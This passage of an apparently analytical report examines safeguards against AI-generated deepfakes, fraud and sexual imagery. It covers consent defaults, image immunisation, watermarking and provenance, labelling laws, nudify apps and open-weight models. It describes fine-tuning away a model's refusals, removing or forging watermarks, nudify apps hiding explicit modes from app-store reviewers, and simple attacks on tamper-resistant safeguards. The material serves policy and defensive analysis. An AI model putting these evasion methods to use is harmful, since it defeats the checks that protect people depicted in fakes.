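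Meta launched an AI image feature on 7 July and removed it on 10 July, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026). The company relied on filters meant to prevent violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. That approach treats a likeness as harmless unless the picture is visibly abusive. The advocacy group Public Citizen, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all objected, and CAA demanded clear, documented consent for any use. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the company said it had intended to provide a useful creative tool.

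The choice of default matters because most people never change a setting. Suppose that 40 of 100 account holders would be happy to appear in other people's pictures and 60 would object, but only one in ten of each group ever opens the settings. If people must opt in, 4 are available, 36 willing people are left out, and nobody appears against their wishes. If they must opt out, all 40 willing people are available, but so are 54 who object. Leaving out a willing person means that a friend can't make a joke picture of them, while including someone who objects exposes them to unwanted pictures through a feature they may not know exists.

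A product could make both errors less often by asking the friend for permission when someone requests the picture. The user would have to wait for an answer, but the company would no longer have to treat silence as permission.

### Changing a photograph to protect it

People who don't trust companies to ask for consent can try to protect their photographs before posting them. They can use software that makes changes people can barely see but that disrupt a generative model, which researchers call image immunisation.

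The changes exploit how the model works. When a model turns a photograph into a video, it repeatedly refers back to the photograph to decide what each frame should contain. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *I2V-DETACH*, measure this with attention scores, numbers inside the model that control how strongly one part of its input influences another. Let x be the photograph and δ the change to it. Let A be the average score linking the video frames to the photograph, and B the average score linking the frames to one another. The software looks for the δ that makes

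A(x + δ) − B(x + δ)

as small as possible, without changing any colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The frames then depend more on each other and less on the photograph, so the person in the video should gradually stop resembling the person in the picture.

The researchers measured how closely the videos matched the original photographs, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Video model | Ordinary photograph | Protected photograph |
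|---|---:|---:|
| CogVideoX, used to design the changes | 89.2 | 65.5 |
| LTX-Video | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 87.3 | 79.1 |
| Wan 2.1, a larger open-weight model | 92.4 | 83.3 |
| Luma Ray 3.2, a commercial product | 83.6 | 78.6 |

The method worked well on CogVideoX, where the researchers could examine the model's internal workings. Twenty people rated how faithfully its videos preserved the photograph, from 1 to 5, and gave the new method 1.46 and four earlier methods between 3.33 and 4.34. But a person posting a photograph cannot know which model an abuser will choose, and the effect on the commercial product was only about a fifth as large. The scores also cover whole pictures, not just faces. Lee and colleagues report some failures in which the background or colour changed while much of the original remained.

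Ordinary processing weakens the protection. Saving the picture as a JPEG, a common format that discards fine detail, raised the CogVideoX score from 65.5 to 74.3, though a version of the protection designed to survive such processing kept the score to 66.6. The owner also has to choose the protection before posting a photograph, so pictures already online don't have it, and an abuser can keep trying new models against it as they appear.

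Protecting each photograph takes about ten minutes on an expensive A100 processor. A social network that wanted to protect a million uploads a day would need nearly 7,000 of these processors running constantly. Lee and colleagues also tested a single pattern that could be added to any photograph with little computation, but it lowered the CogVideoX score only to 83.5. Either version can also interfere with uses the owner wants, such as animating a family portrait. For now, the method may hinder a casual abuser, but it can't replace consent checks in the product itself.

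### What honest users pay

Identity checks create a record that connects a person's name to everything they ask for. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a thief could steal the record or a government could demand it. Wybitul suggests leaving verification to outside companies that already do it. The chatbot company might then learn only that a user qualifies, but somebody would still hold the documents. Consent checks require a face or a voice, which nobody can change after a leak. Sora's users gave theirs to an app that closed within seven months. OpenAI promises in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to delete their data permanently, but users can't check that it does.

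Any check will exclude some people through no fault of their own. If 2% of a chatbot's billion users lacked an acceptable document, an identity requirement would exclude 20 million people. Checks on profession would exclude others, including freelancers, independent researchers and people whose employers won't answer emails from a verification company.

The loss of anonymous speech is harder to measure. Fred Heiding, the researcher behind the phishing experiments, told Ostrovsky that platforms like Sora should adopt better know-your-customer checks, which require verified identification, because they let the authorities trace illegal behaviour. He acknowledged that Western societies value anonymity, but argued that it makes rules against such behaviour hard to enforce. Anonymity also protects a nurse who wants help writing a complaint about her hospital, or a cartoonist whose government jails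 cartoonists. If they had to identify themselves, the fear of exposure might be enough to stop them, even if the company never misused its records.

Strict checks also take time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders early access to powerful AI, describes background checks, a stated use, staff details, regular revalidation and physical security keys. The riskiest models might be available only on secured terminals in controlled buildings. A security firm can plan for these requirements, but an illustrator with a deadline this afternoon could not meet them in time.

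Identity checks are also becoming easier to fool. Bradbury notes that criminals already collect public Instagram photographs to make deepfakes that pass these checks. Better synthetic media therefore weakens one of the defences against its own misuse, and companies may respond by demanding more evidence from honest users.

### When the costs are worth paying

The case for checks on users is strongest when an ability is dangerous and the victim has no other protection. The Consumer Federation of America argues that people whose voices are cloned cannot protect themselves, and cannot pursue a culprit who registered under a false name. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues more broadly that checks should increase with a system's abilities. Small educational models would be open to everyone, while more capable ones might require registration, verified identity and monitoring,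 so that someone identifiable is accountable and others can intervene.

Opponents can reply that verifying a user's identity doesn't show what the user intends to do, that criminals can borrow or buy verified accounts, and that anyone turned away can use a less careful product. The check would burden only honest users, while the fraud might move elsewhere. A company that controls access to a general writing tool would also have considerable power over who gets help expressing themselves well.

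Whether a check on users is worthwhile depends partly on the share who are malicious. As an invented example, suppose a check costs each honest user £5 on average, counting time, privacy and exclusion, and stops half of the malicious users. If 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, the check costs honest users £9,990 for each malicious user stopped. If 1 in 50 is, it costs them £490. The check is worthwhile only if stopping a malicious user prevents more harm than this, after subtracting any harm the person goes on to do by other means.

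By that standard, consent checks for copying a living person's voice or face look worthwhile. They affect only people who use that feature, one check can cover many later recordings, and few fraudsters can imitate a stranger's grandson unaided. Identity checks for writing don't look worthwhile, because they would burden nearly everyone and a fraudster can write Tom's three sentences by hand. Realistic pictures of politicians are the hardest case, because requiring consent would let politicians veto them, and requiring identification would deter some forgers but also the satirists who have most reason to stay anonymous.

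## Marking generated media with labels and watermarks

A company that marks its output can make a realistic picture of a president for anyone who asks. It doesn't have to find out whether the user is a satirist or a forger, because both pictures carry a signal that lets later viewers discover that software made them. Users don't have to identify themselves, and the mark leaves the content almost unchanged. Marking therefore seems to limit a model's usefulness less than any other available safeguard. It also addresses deception directly, which filters can rarely do.

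Marking generated media prevents harm only if the tool adds the mark, the mark survives until the picture reaches a viewer, and the viewer checks for it. Knowing that the picture is generated must also reduce the harm.

### Signed records

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. It works in four steps:

1. The image generator writes a short record of which program made the picture, when, and with what edits.
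2. It adds a hash of the picture, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the company, much as a certificate links a secure website to its owner.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and certificate.

A valid signature is strong evidence that the named company's software issued that exact file, since nobody can forge one without the key. Cameras can also sign their photographs, so the standard can provide evidence that a picture is genuine.

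The record is easily lost because it is stored separately from the picture within the file. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites remove such data from uploaded files.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself. For its SynthID watermark, Google DeepMind trained two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes across the whole picture, and the other learns to recognise them even after someone edits it. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the mark is invisible to the naked eye and survives cropping and ordinary photo editing.

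A watermark usually holds much less information than a signed record. For example, it may show that a Google tool was involved, but not what the tool did. OpenAI uses both methods for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, so that the watermark remains if the record is lost. The company concedes that "there is no single solution to provenance".

### How a watermark changes the choice of words

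A sentence has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to work through the choice of words. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, holds a small tournament before each word. In its simplest form:

1. The model calculates the probability of every possible next word, as usual.
2. The program draws two candidates according to those probabilities. Both may be the same word.
3. A function with a secret key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The score depends on the candidate and the few words before it, and looks random to anyone without the key.
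4. The program keeps the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

Suppose the model is writing Tom's email and has reached "send me your changes as soon as". It gives "possible" a probability of 60% and "you" 40%.

| Score of "possible" | Score of "you" | Chance that the program writes "possible" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% |

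The four cases are equally likely, and the last column averages 60%. So across many different contexts, the model uses each word as often as it would without the watermark. But anyone with the key can recompute the scores and will find more 1s than unwatermarked text would have.

How many depends on how much choice the model had. Let c be the chance that both candidates are the same word. If they differ, the winner scores 1 in three cases out of four, and if they are the same, it scores 1 half the time. The expected share of 1s is therefore

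¾ × (1 − c) + ½ × c = ¾ − c/4

The expected share is 50% in ordinary text and 65% in watermarked text when c is 0.4. When only one continuation makes sense, as in "the capital of France is", c is close to 1 and the watermark almost disappears.

The detector counts the 1s in a text of n words and measures how far the count is above half, in standard deviations:

z = (number of 1s − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

A watermarked text of 200 words would have about 130 ones, which gives a z of 4.2. Unmarked writing would reach that count by chance about once in 75,000 texts. Tom's email has only 44 words, so the expected count would be 29 ones, with a z of 2.1. About 1 in 40 unmarked emails of that length would score as high. The real system collects more evidence by running many rounds for each word, but short, predictable texts are still the hardest to identify. Rewriting or translating a text also weakens the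 signal, because it replaces the words that produced the scores.

### The test on Gemini's users

Google DeepMind tested whether users would notice the watermark and published the result in Nature in October 2024. It watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on answers with and without it. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

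Few safeguards have evidence this good that they barely reduce a model's usefulness. Most people never rate an answer, so the test could have missed a loss of quality that mattered to a small group, such as poets. But the method should preserve the model's usual word frequencies, and nothing in the ratings suggests that it doesn't. The experiment measured answer quality and did not test whether the watermark prevented deception.

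Since then, companies have adopted watermarks mostly for pictures, video and sound. Google says it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to TalkAndroid's *It's official*, which also lists the voice company ElevenLabs among the firms adopting SynthID. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Google offered a detector to journalists and other early testers in 2025, then built detection into Gemini, Chrome and Search. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a picture or video, but not text such as a suspicious email. Novak points out that the site recognises only media from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

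### Why no watermark survives every edit

Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and several other computer scientists proved a limit on watermarks in their 2023 paper *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if nobody without the key can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. Under two assumptions, no watermark is strong:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still a good answer to the original request.
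- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

After enough such changes, the output is close to a random pick from all the good answers, wherever it started. A useful detector can't flag most good answers, because it would then constantly flag the work of innocent writers, so it probably won't flag this output. The attacker can make these changes without knowing how the watermark works.

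The assumptions are plausible for essays and landscapes, which can be good in many ways, but less plausible for outputs with few acceptable versions. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing it, so a weaker model may be enough for the first assumption. But the proof doesn't show that removing a watermark is easy, and it doesn't apply to people who never try to remove one. The person who made a fake photograph of a Filipino politician told the news agency AFP that it was "for fun" (RNZ, 2025). He added an "AI generated" label himself after the photograph had been viewed more than a million times. A watermark that survives ordinary sharing is enough for a case like that.

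### Forged marks and public detectors

An attacker can also put a false mark on a genuine picture. If someone photographs a politician taking a bribe, the politician's allies might add an AI watermark to the photograph and dismiss it as a deepfake. A company that publishes its watermark detector makes such forgery easier, because forgers can adjust a picture until the detector finds a watermark. But if the company keeps the detector private, the public has to trust the company's answers.

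The most recent attempt to escape this dilemma is Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*. Their method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It has three steps:

1. The generator combines a secret key with the prompt, the model's name and other settings. From these it computes a pattern of pluses and minuses, and adds the pattern to the random noise from which the picture will develop.
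2. It issues a receipt, which proves that the pattern came from the right key without disclosing the key. The receipt also contains a hash of the finished picture's exact pixels.
3. A checker runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the original noise, scores how well it matches the pattern, and verifies the receipt.

To save computing time, the proof checks only 32 of the pattern's 1,000 positions, which depend on the picture's hash. If a forger's pattern is wrong at q positions, the chance that all 32 checks miss the errors is at most

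(1 − q/1,000)³²

With 125 wrong positions, the forger escapes detection about 1.3% of the time, and with 500, less than once in 4 billion times. This calculation assumes the forger settles on one picture and pattern in advance. Someone who could keep trying new ones would have more chances to escape detection.

Ko and Kim gave a simulated forger full access to each detector. The detectors for all six earlier watermarks they tested accepted every forgery. PP-Mark's detector accepted 76% when it checked only the score, and none when it also checked the receipt. PP-Mark was also harder to remove. In one type of removal test, it survived in 98% of pictures, while three of the earlier marks survived in at most 6%.

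The full check works only on the exact picture that left the generator. If a social network compresses the file, the pixels no longer match the receipt, and only the score remains, which can be forged. Ko and Kim estimate that each receipt takes 17 seconds of computing and 2.81 megabytes. At that speed, OpenAI would need about 112,000 machines running constantly to issue one for each of its 4 billion pictures a week. The experiments used two older versions of Stable Diffusion, and no large company has adopted the method. Ko and Kim also warn that better provenance makes generated media easier to trace, which could endanger people who need anonymity.

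### What the law requires

Governments like marking for the same reasons companies do. California's AI Transparency Act and the marking rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act both took effect on 2 August 2026. Dynamis LLP's *August Is Upon Us* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, kept the August date but treated systems already on the European market separately. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports that all providers in the Union must make their content detectable by 2 December 2026.

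California has already amended its AI transparency law. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) summarises the amendment, SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Media covered | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required, with the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier |
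| Visible label | People or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it | Providers no longer have to offer users one |
| Free checking tool | 82 companies have promised one under a voluntary code | Required |
| Who is covered | Providers offering their systems in the Union | Providers accessible in the state, whatever their size |

Both laws limit the burden on honest users. Under Article 50, the makers of an obviously satirical or artistic deepfake can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Until 2029, California exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, which should cover many synthetic voices for people with ALS. California's law also requires hidden marks to record whether the system created or altered the content, but cropping or a change of colour doesn't count as an alteration.

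Neither law would do much about deceptive writing. California's law doesn't cover text. Europe's requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An outlet that edited and published an article by one of the Iranian operation's invented journalists could have qualified for this exemption.

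California's requirement that marks be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove is ambitious, given the proof in *Watermarks in the Sand*. The amendment also lets providers restrict access to their checking tools to prevent misuse. Ko and Kim's results give providers a good reason to do so, but a restriction could also keep out journalists who need to check media quickly.

Connecticut, Utah and Washington had passed labelling laws by June 2026, according to Pluribus News' *New laws require labels on AI-generated content* (2026). Sen. Warner's office (2026) has announced a national AI Labeling Act, which is still a bill.

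### Whether anyone can read the marks

A hidden mark is useless to viewers who can't read it. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for checking tools from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

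Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real instead of looking for a special tool. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well this works by generating fake election pictures and asking chatbots whether they were authentic. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at this. They sometimes mistook pictures they had generated themselves for real photographs, connected them to news events and credited them to real people.

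The researchers repeated the test after California's law took effect, and the chatbots still failed to recognise generated images. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that the pictures must now contain digital labels, but most chatbots don't check for them. The law requires a company to provide a checking tool, but none of the duties Morrison Foerster lists requires the company's chatbot to use one. This failure is much easier to fix than a weak watermark, because a chatbot could run the available detectors whenever someone uploads a picture and asks where it came from.

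Norden noted in August that one company's tool might not be able to read another's marks. The amended law requires marks that comply with or can work alongside widely recognised standards. That should help, but a viewer who doesn't know which program made a picture may still have to try several tools.

Connecting a chatbot to a detector also creates new errors, because the chatbot may misinterpret a watermark that the detector found correctly. Gemini can check for SynthID, but The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers about an altered photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI but, in a third test, reported that Google's AI had not made the image. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes similar contradictions about a single video within one conversation. When Novak had Gemini create a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton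 with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot, Gemini described it as a real photograph to which someone had added Grimace.

False alarms can harm honest people. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labelled five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Even an accurate label can put a lightly retouched portrait in the same category as an invented scene.

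Tools that judge a picture by its appearance, without looking for a mark, often mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of these tools in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. Together, the tools misidentified 13.33% of authentic images, and the worst misidentified 40%.

Visible labels would need no detector, but companies and lawmakers have been moving away from them. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that Gemini put a visible watermark on its pictures in the spring but no longer did so in October. Illustrators will prefer pictures without a logo in the corner, but voters now have to suspect a picture before they can learn anything about its origin.

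### Which harms a label can reduce

Marks work best when a false picture depends on being believed and someone has the time and motive to check it. In July 2026 a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely before Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Full Fact used the same kind of mark as evidence against a false crowd picture in *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march*. That picture had also been online for months before the march, which gave the fact-checkers a second proof.

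Both checks came after people had shared the pictures. At that stage, a fact-checker can only limit deception that an editor could have prevented by checking before publication. Social networks could do more by checking every upload and displaying a label automatically, so that viewers would not each need to be suspicious.

Some political harm remains even when everyone reads the label. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that voters may keep the negative feelings an advertisement gave them about a candidate even when they recognise it as synthetic. In the same article, the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues that the greater danger is people dismissing real evidence as fake. The absence of an AI watermark doesn't prove that a photograph is real. A signed record from the camera is better evidence, but most photographs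 don't have one.

Labels usually arrive too late or reveal too little to prevent fraud. A grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice on the phone has no file to check. An email program might detect that a model wrote an urgent request, but the supposed sender may really have written it with a chatbot. So many people now write with AI that its use is poor evidence of dishonesty.

A label helps the woman in a fake sexual image least, because the picture can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. The label might help her convince an employer that the scene never happened, and the unique identifier that California requires might help investigators find the account that made the image, if the company has kept a record. Both benefits come after someone has made the picture, and the second depends on stored user histories, which threaten honest users' privacy.

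Marking can also make unmarked fakes more convincing. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 political pictures, of which 900 are real and 100 are synthetic. Ordinary users made 90 of the synthetic ones with mainstream tools that add a watermark, and forgers made the other 10 with models that don't. A perfect watermark detector would flag the 90 and leave 910 pictures, about 99% of them real. A voter who trusted every unmarked picture would nearly always be right, but would believe all 10 forgeries.

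## Open models and tools built for abuse

Forgers can avoid watermarks by running an open-weight model on their own computers, where they can also leave out its filters and account checks.

### What a developer gives up

Trained refusals are harder to avoid than filters because they are part of the model's weights. But anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, with little loss of ability, as Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. People have already done this to popular open models and published the modified versions, so a user who doesn't know how to fine-tune can download a model that no longer refuses.

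Refusals can also weaken by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for text models, cites evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them. A shop that trains an open model on its own customer emails might make it more likely to write fraudulent ones when asked.

A company that hosts its own model can tighten a filter for every user at once, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied. Rescorla adds that attacks improve with time, so a model that looked safe on release may not stay safe.

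Two image models from 2022 show how much abuse can depend on the way a model is released. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which ran only on the company's computers, with Stability AI's first Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. Researchers got some explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual fakes of particular people on a large scale. Stable Diffusion had a nudity filter that users could easily switch off, and within months online communities were using the model to make such fakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, because OpenAI had also filtered explicit pictures out of its training data. Closed products can fail badly too, as xAI's Grok did when people used it to undress women in photographs.

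### Models made to depict one person

People often share variants of open models that have been fine-tuned on photographs of a particular person to generate images of that person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute provide the fullest count in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and collected every variant that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check found that nearly all of these were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person.

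By December 2024 there were 34,439 downloadable models for generating images of specific people, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were small add-on files that adjust an existing model, which are much cheaper to make than a full model. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

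The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux model families, using their names and descriptions. About 2,000 were made to depict real people, and 96% of those variants depicted women.

These figures measure availability rather than abuse, since a single download could lead to thousands of pictures or none. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures themselves. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such tags, because Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people.

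Civitai's rules made a difference where it enforced them. The site had blocked hundreds of attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variant designed to produce realistic pictures of children. Uploads of celebrity variants were also concentrated, with one person responsible for 975 and about half of the 2,804 uploaders having uploaded only one each.

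### Services that undress people

"Nudify" apps and websites run a model for their users, so most people who want a fake nude don't need to download one. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers publish open models, a few sites distribute them, many people adapt them for sexual content, and apps offer the results to anyone with a photograph. In the researchers' searches, Alibaba's Wan 2.x family of open video models accounted for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos there, so much of its dominance reflects its general popularity.

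Prevention by design depends on makers who want to prevent harm, but nudify apps are built for abuse, and some of their makers try to avoid detection. WIRED and the non-profit AI Forensics found more than 400 apps and web domains hiding sexual deepfake tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). The apps posed as everyday services such as pet portraits and language lessons (Patel, *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, 2026). Each newly downloaded app contacted a server that controlled whether it showed the harmless version or the explicit one, so an app store reviewer could test the app and find nothing wrong.

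Estimates of the size of this business vary widely. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) identified 135 apps that could undress people and were available to test accounts registered to a 13-year-old. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but those totals cover all uses of the apps. Mantzarlis's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025) estimated that the nudifier economy was worth up to $36 million a year, which is probably a better guide to the trade itself, though it is older. Many customers come from mainstream sites. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) reports an Institute for Strategic Dialogue finding that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps in about four months.

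Ordinary apps without filters can also be used for abuse. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 face-swap apps by trying to put a generated face on a nude body. 70% of the apps allowed it, although none was advertised as a nudifier. A guardrail would make these apps only slightly less useful, because people who swap faces with their friends as a joke rarely need a nude body.

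AI Forensics found a similar gap on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, which also hosts free demonstrations called Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report that only 3% of the popular Spaces they examined checked the output, and none checked the request. Seven of nine leading image-editing models removed a woman's top when asked in plain words. (The woman in the test picture did not exist.)

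The researchers then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a child. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable.

Those shares don't describe image editing in general. People who have met refusals elsewhere may look for an unfiltered tool, and the error message may have led some to rephrase and try again. But the people making these requests were using a website, not running a model on their own computers. Bouchaud and Semenzin say this is typical, which means a company hosting the model could still check most requests. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that a prototype could automatically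 find Spaces that can undress people in images.

### How much one guardrail prevents

The marginal risk of a product is the harm it enables beyond what people could do without it. A guardrail can prevent only that added harm, so its value depends on what people do after a refusal.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use an image product to make fake nudes, and a new guardrail blocks all of them. Some give up, some switch to another tool, and others can't find or operate one. Suppose also that the people who switch are the most active.

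| Response to the guardrail | People | Fakes each would have made | Fakes prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Give up, although they could switch | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Were never able to switch | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Switch to another tool | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,700 in all | 700 |

The guardrail stops 70% of the people who try to make fakes but prevents only 19% of the fakes. Both figures matter, because a teenager who gives up after one refusal spares a classmate, even if other people still make many fakes.

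The result also depends on products the company doesn't control. If a free nudify site starts advertising widely, the 200 people who couldn't switch now can, and perhaps half of the 500 will no longer give up. The same guardrail then prevents 250 fakes, or about 7%.

Substitutes also affect how much over-refusal is worth accepting. For the GPT-4o image generator, the chat model's refusals seemed worthwhile only if the harm from a prohibited picture was more than about five times the benefit of an allowed one. If 81% of the blocked misuse moved elsewhere, as in the first version of the example, that threshold would rise to about 28 times. It would fall back to about 14 times if half of the honest users who were wrongly refused could easily get the same picture from another product.

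A company could use this reasoning to justify having no guardrail, but the argument that abusers will go elsewhere weakens as competitors add guardrails. If five products are equally convenient, the first guardrail may prevent almost no abuse, because people can switch to another product. Once the other four have guardrails, adding one to the fifth stops everyone who can't find or run an open model.

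### Sophisticated and casual abusers

Rescorla's paper, a working draft from July 2026, concludes that "it is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users." Open models can already do much of what such users want, and they would remain available even if developers could make future models impossible to modify. At most, guardrails force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results than the best models produce. Rescorla therefore recommends focusing on limiting the effects of misuse, for example by making it easier to verify who is calling.

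That argument is convincing about what sophisticated users can do, but they don't always do it. The Russian and Iranian influence operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT, presumably because it was convenient, and so gave investigators a record of their work.

Kamachee and colleagues reply to a broader version of the argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag", that safeguards on other models achieve nothing once one dangerous model is available. They argue that small obstacles deter casual users, and that many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers. They compare this with piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find it. The comparison is imperfect because a would-be pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate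 has no legitimate alternative, and so might give up more readily or search harder.

The two papers disagree less than these conclusions suggest. Rescorla also thinks restrictions on mainstream platforms could significantly reduce the amount of abusive sexual material, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. But in Rescorla's own example, app stores ban pornography and users switch to watching it on the web.

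Nobody has established that casual abusers are the majority. The requests Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded show that many people want a tool that works in a browser, but not how many would stop if such tools disappeared. People who can't run a model may still get a fake by asking someone who can. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from a request board on the forum 4chan, 86.1% asked other users for fake sexual images, often of girlfriends, coworkers or classmates.

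### What happened after restrictions

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened when MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including generated ones. MrDeepfakes shut down a week later, saying a service provider had cut it off.

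The researchers examined three other sites. For each section containing sexual fakes, they found a combination of other pornographic sections whose activity had closely matched that section's before the closure. They then used the combination's later activity to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure.

Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. One site's deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week, and the 4chan board gained about 3,300 posts a week. The 4chan result is less certain because there were too few comparison boards for the test to produce strong evidence. On the third site, posts tagged as AI-generated increased, but those tagged "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly.

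These results are good evidence against a large, general decline, but weaker evidence that the closure of MrDeepfakes caused the increase. On the first site, the rise began several weeks before the closure. The comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, so comparing against them couldn't adjust for improvements in AI generators over the same months. MrDeepfakes was also mainly a place to share fakes and find help making them, and closing it didn't disable any generator.

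Civitai came closer to cutting off the tools in May 2025, when it banned models that depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a critical resource for making abusive synthetic media. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban may have made many models harder to find. But users may well have saved the most popular ones, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

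Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained with explicit images filtered out. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images and found at least 179,345 made with version 1 models and only 128 made with version 2. They treat this as a success for filtering, but version 2 was also unpopular for other reasons. A fairer measure is the ratio of explicit variants to ordinary ones, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20. People who wanted explicit pictures could also keep using version 1, which Stability AI could not withdraw.

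### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards last even when someone else has the weights. One method for text models, TAR, repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, measures how harmful the resulting model would be, and adjusts the original weights to make such fine-tuning less effective. Another, SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both and found them vulnerable.

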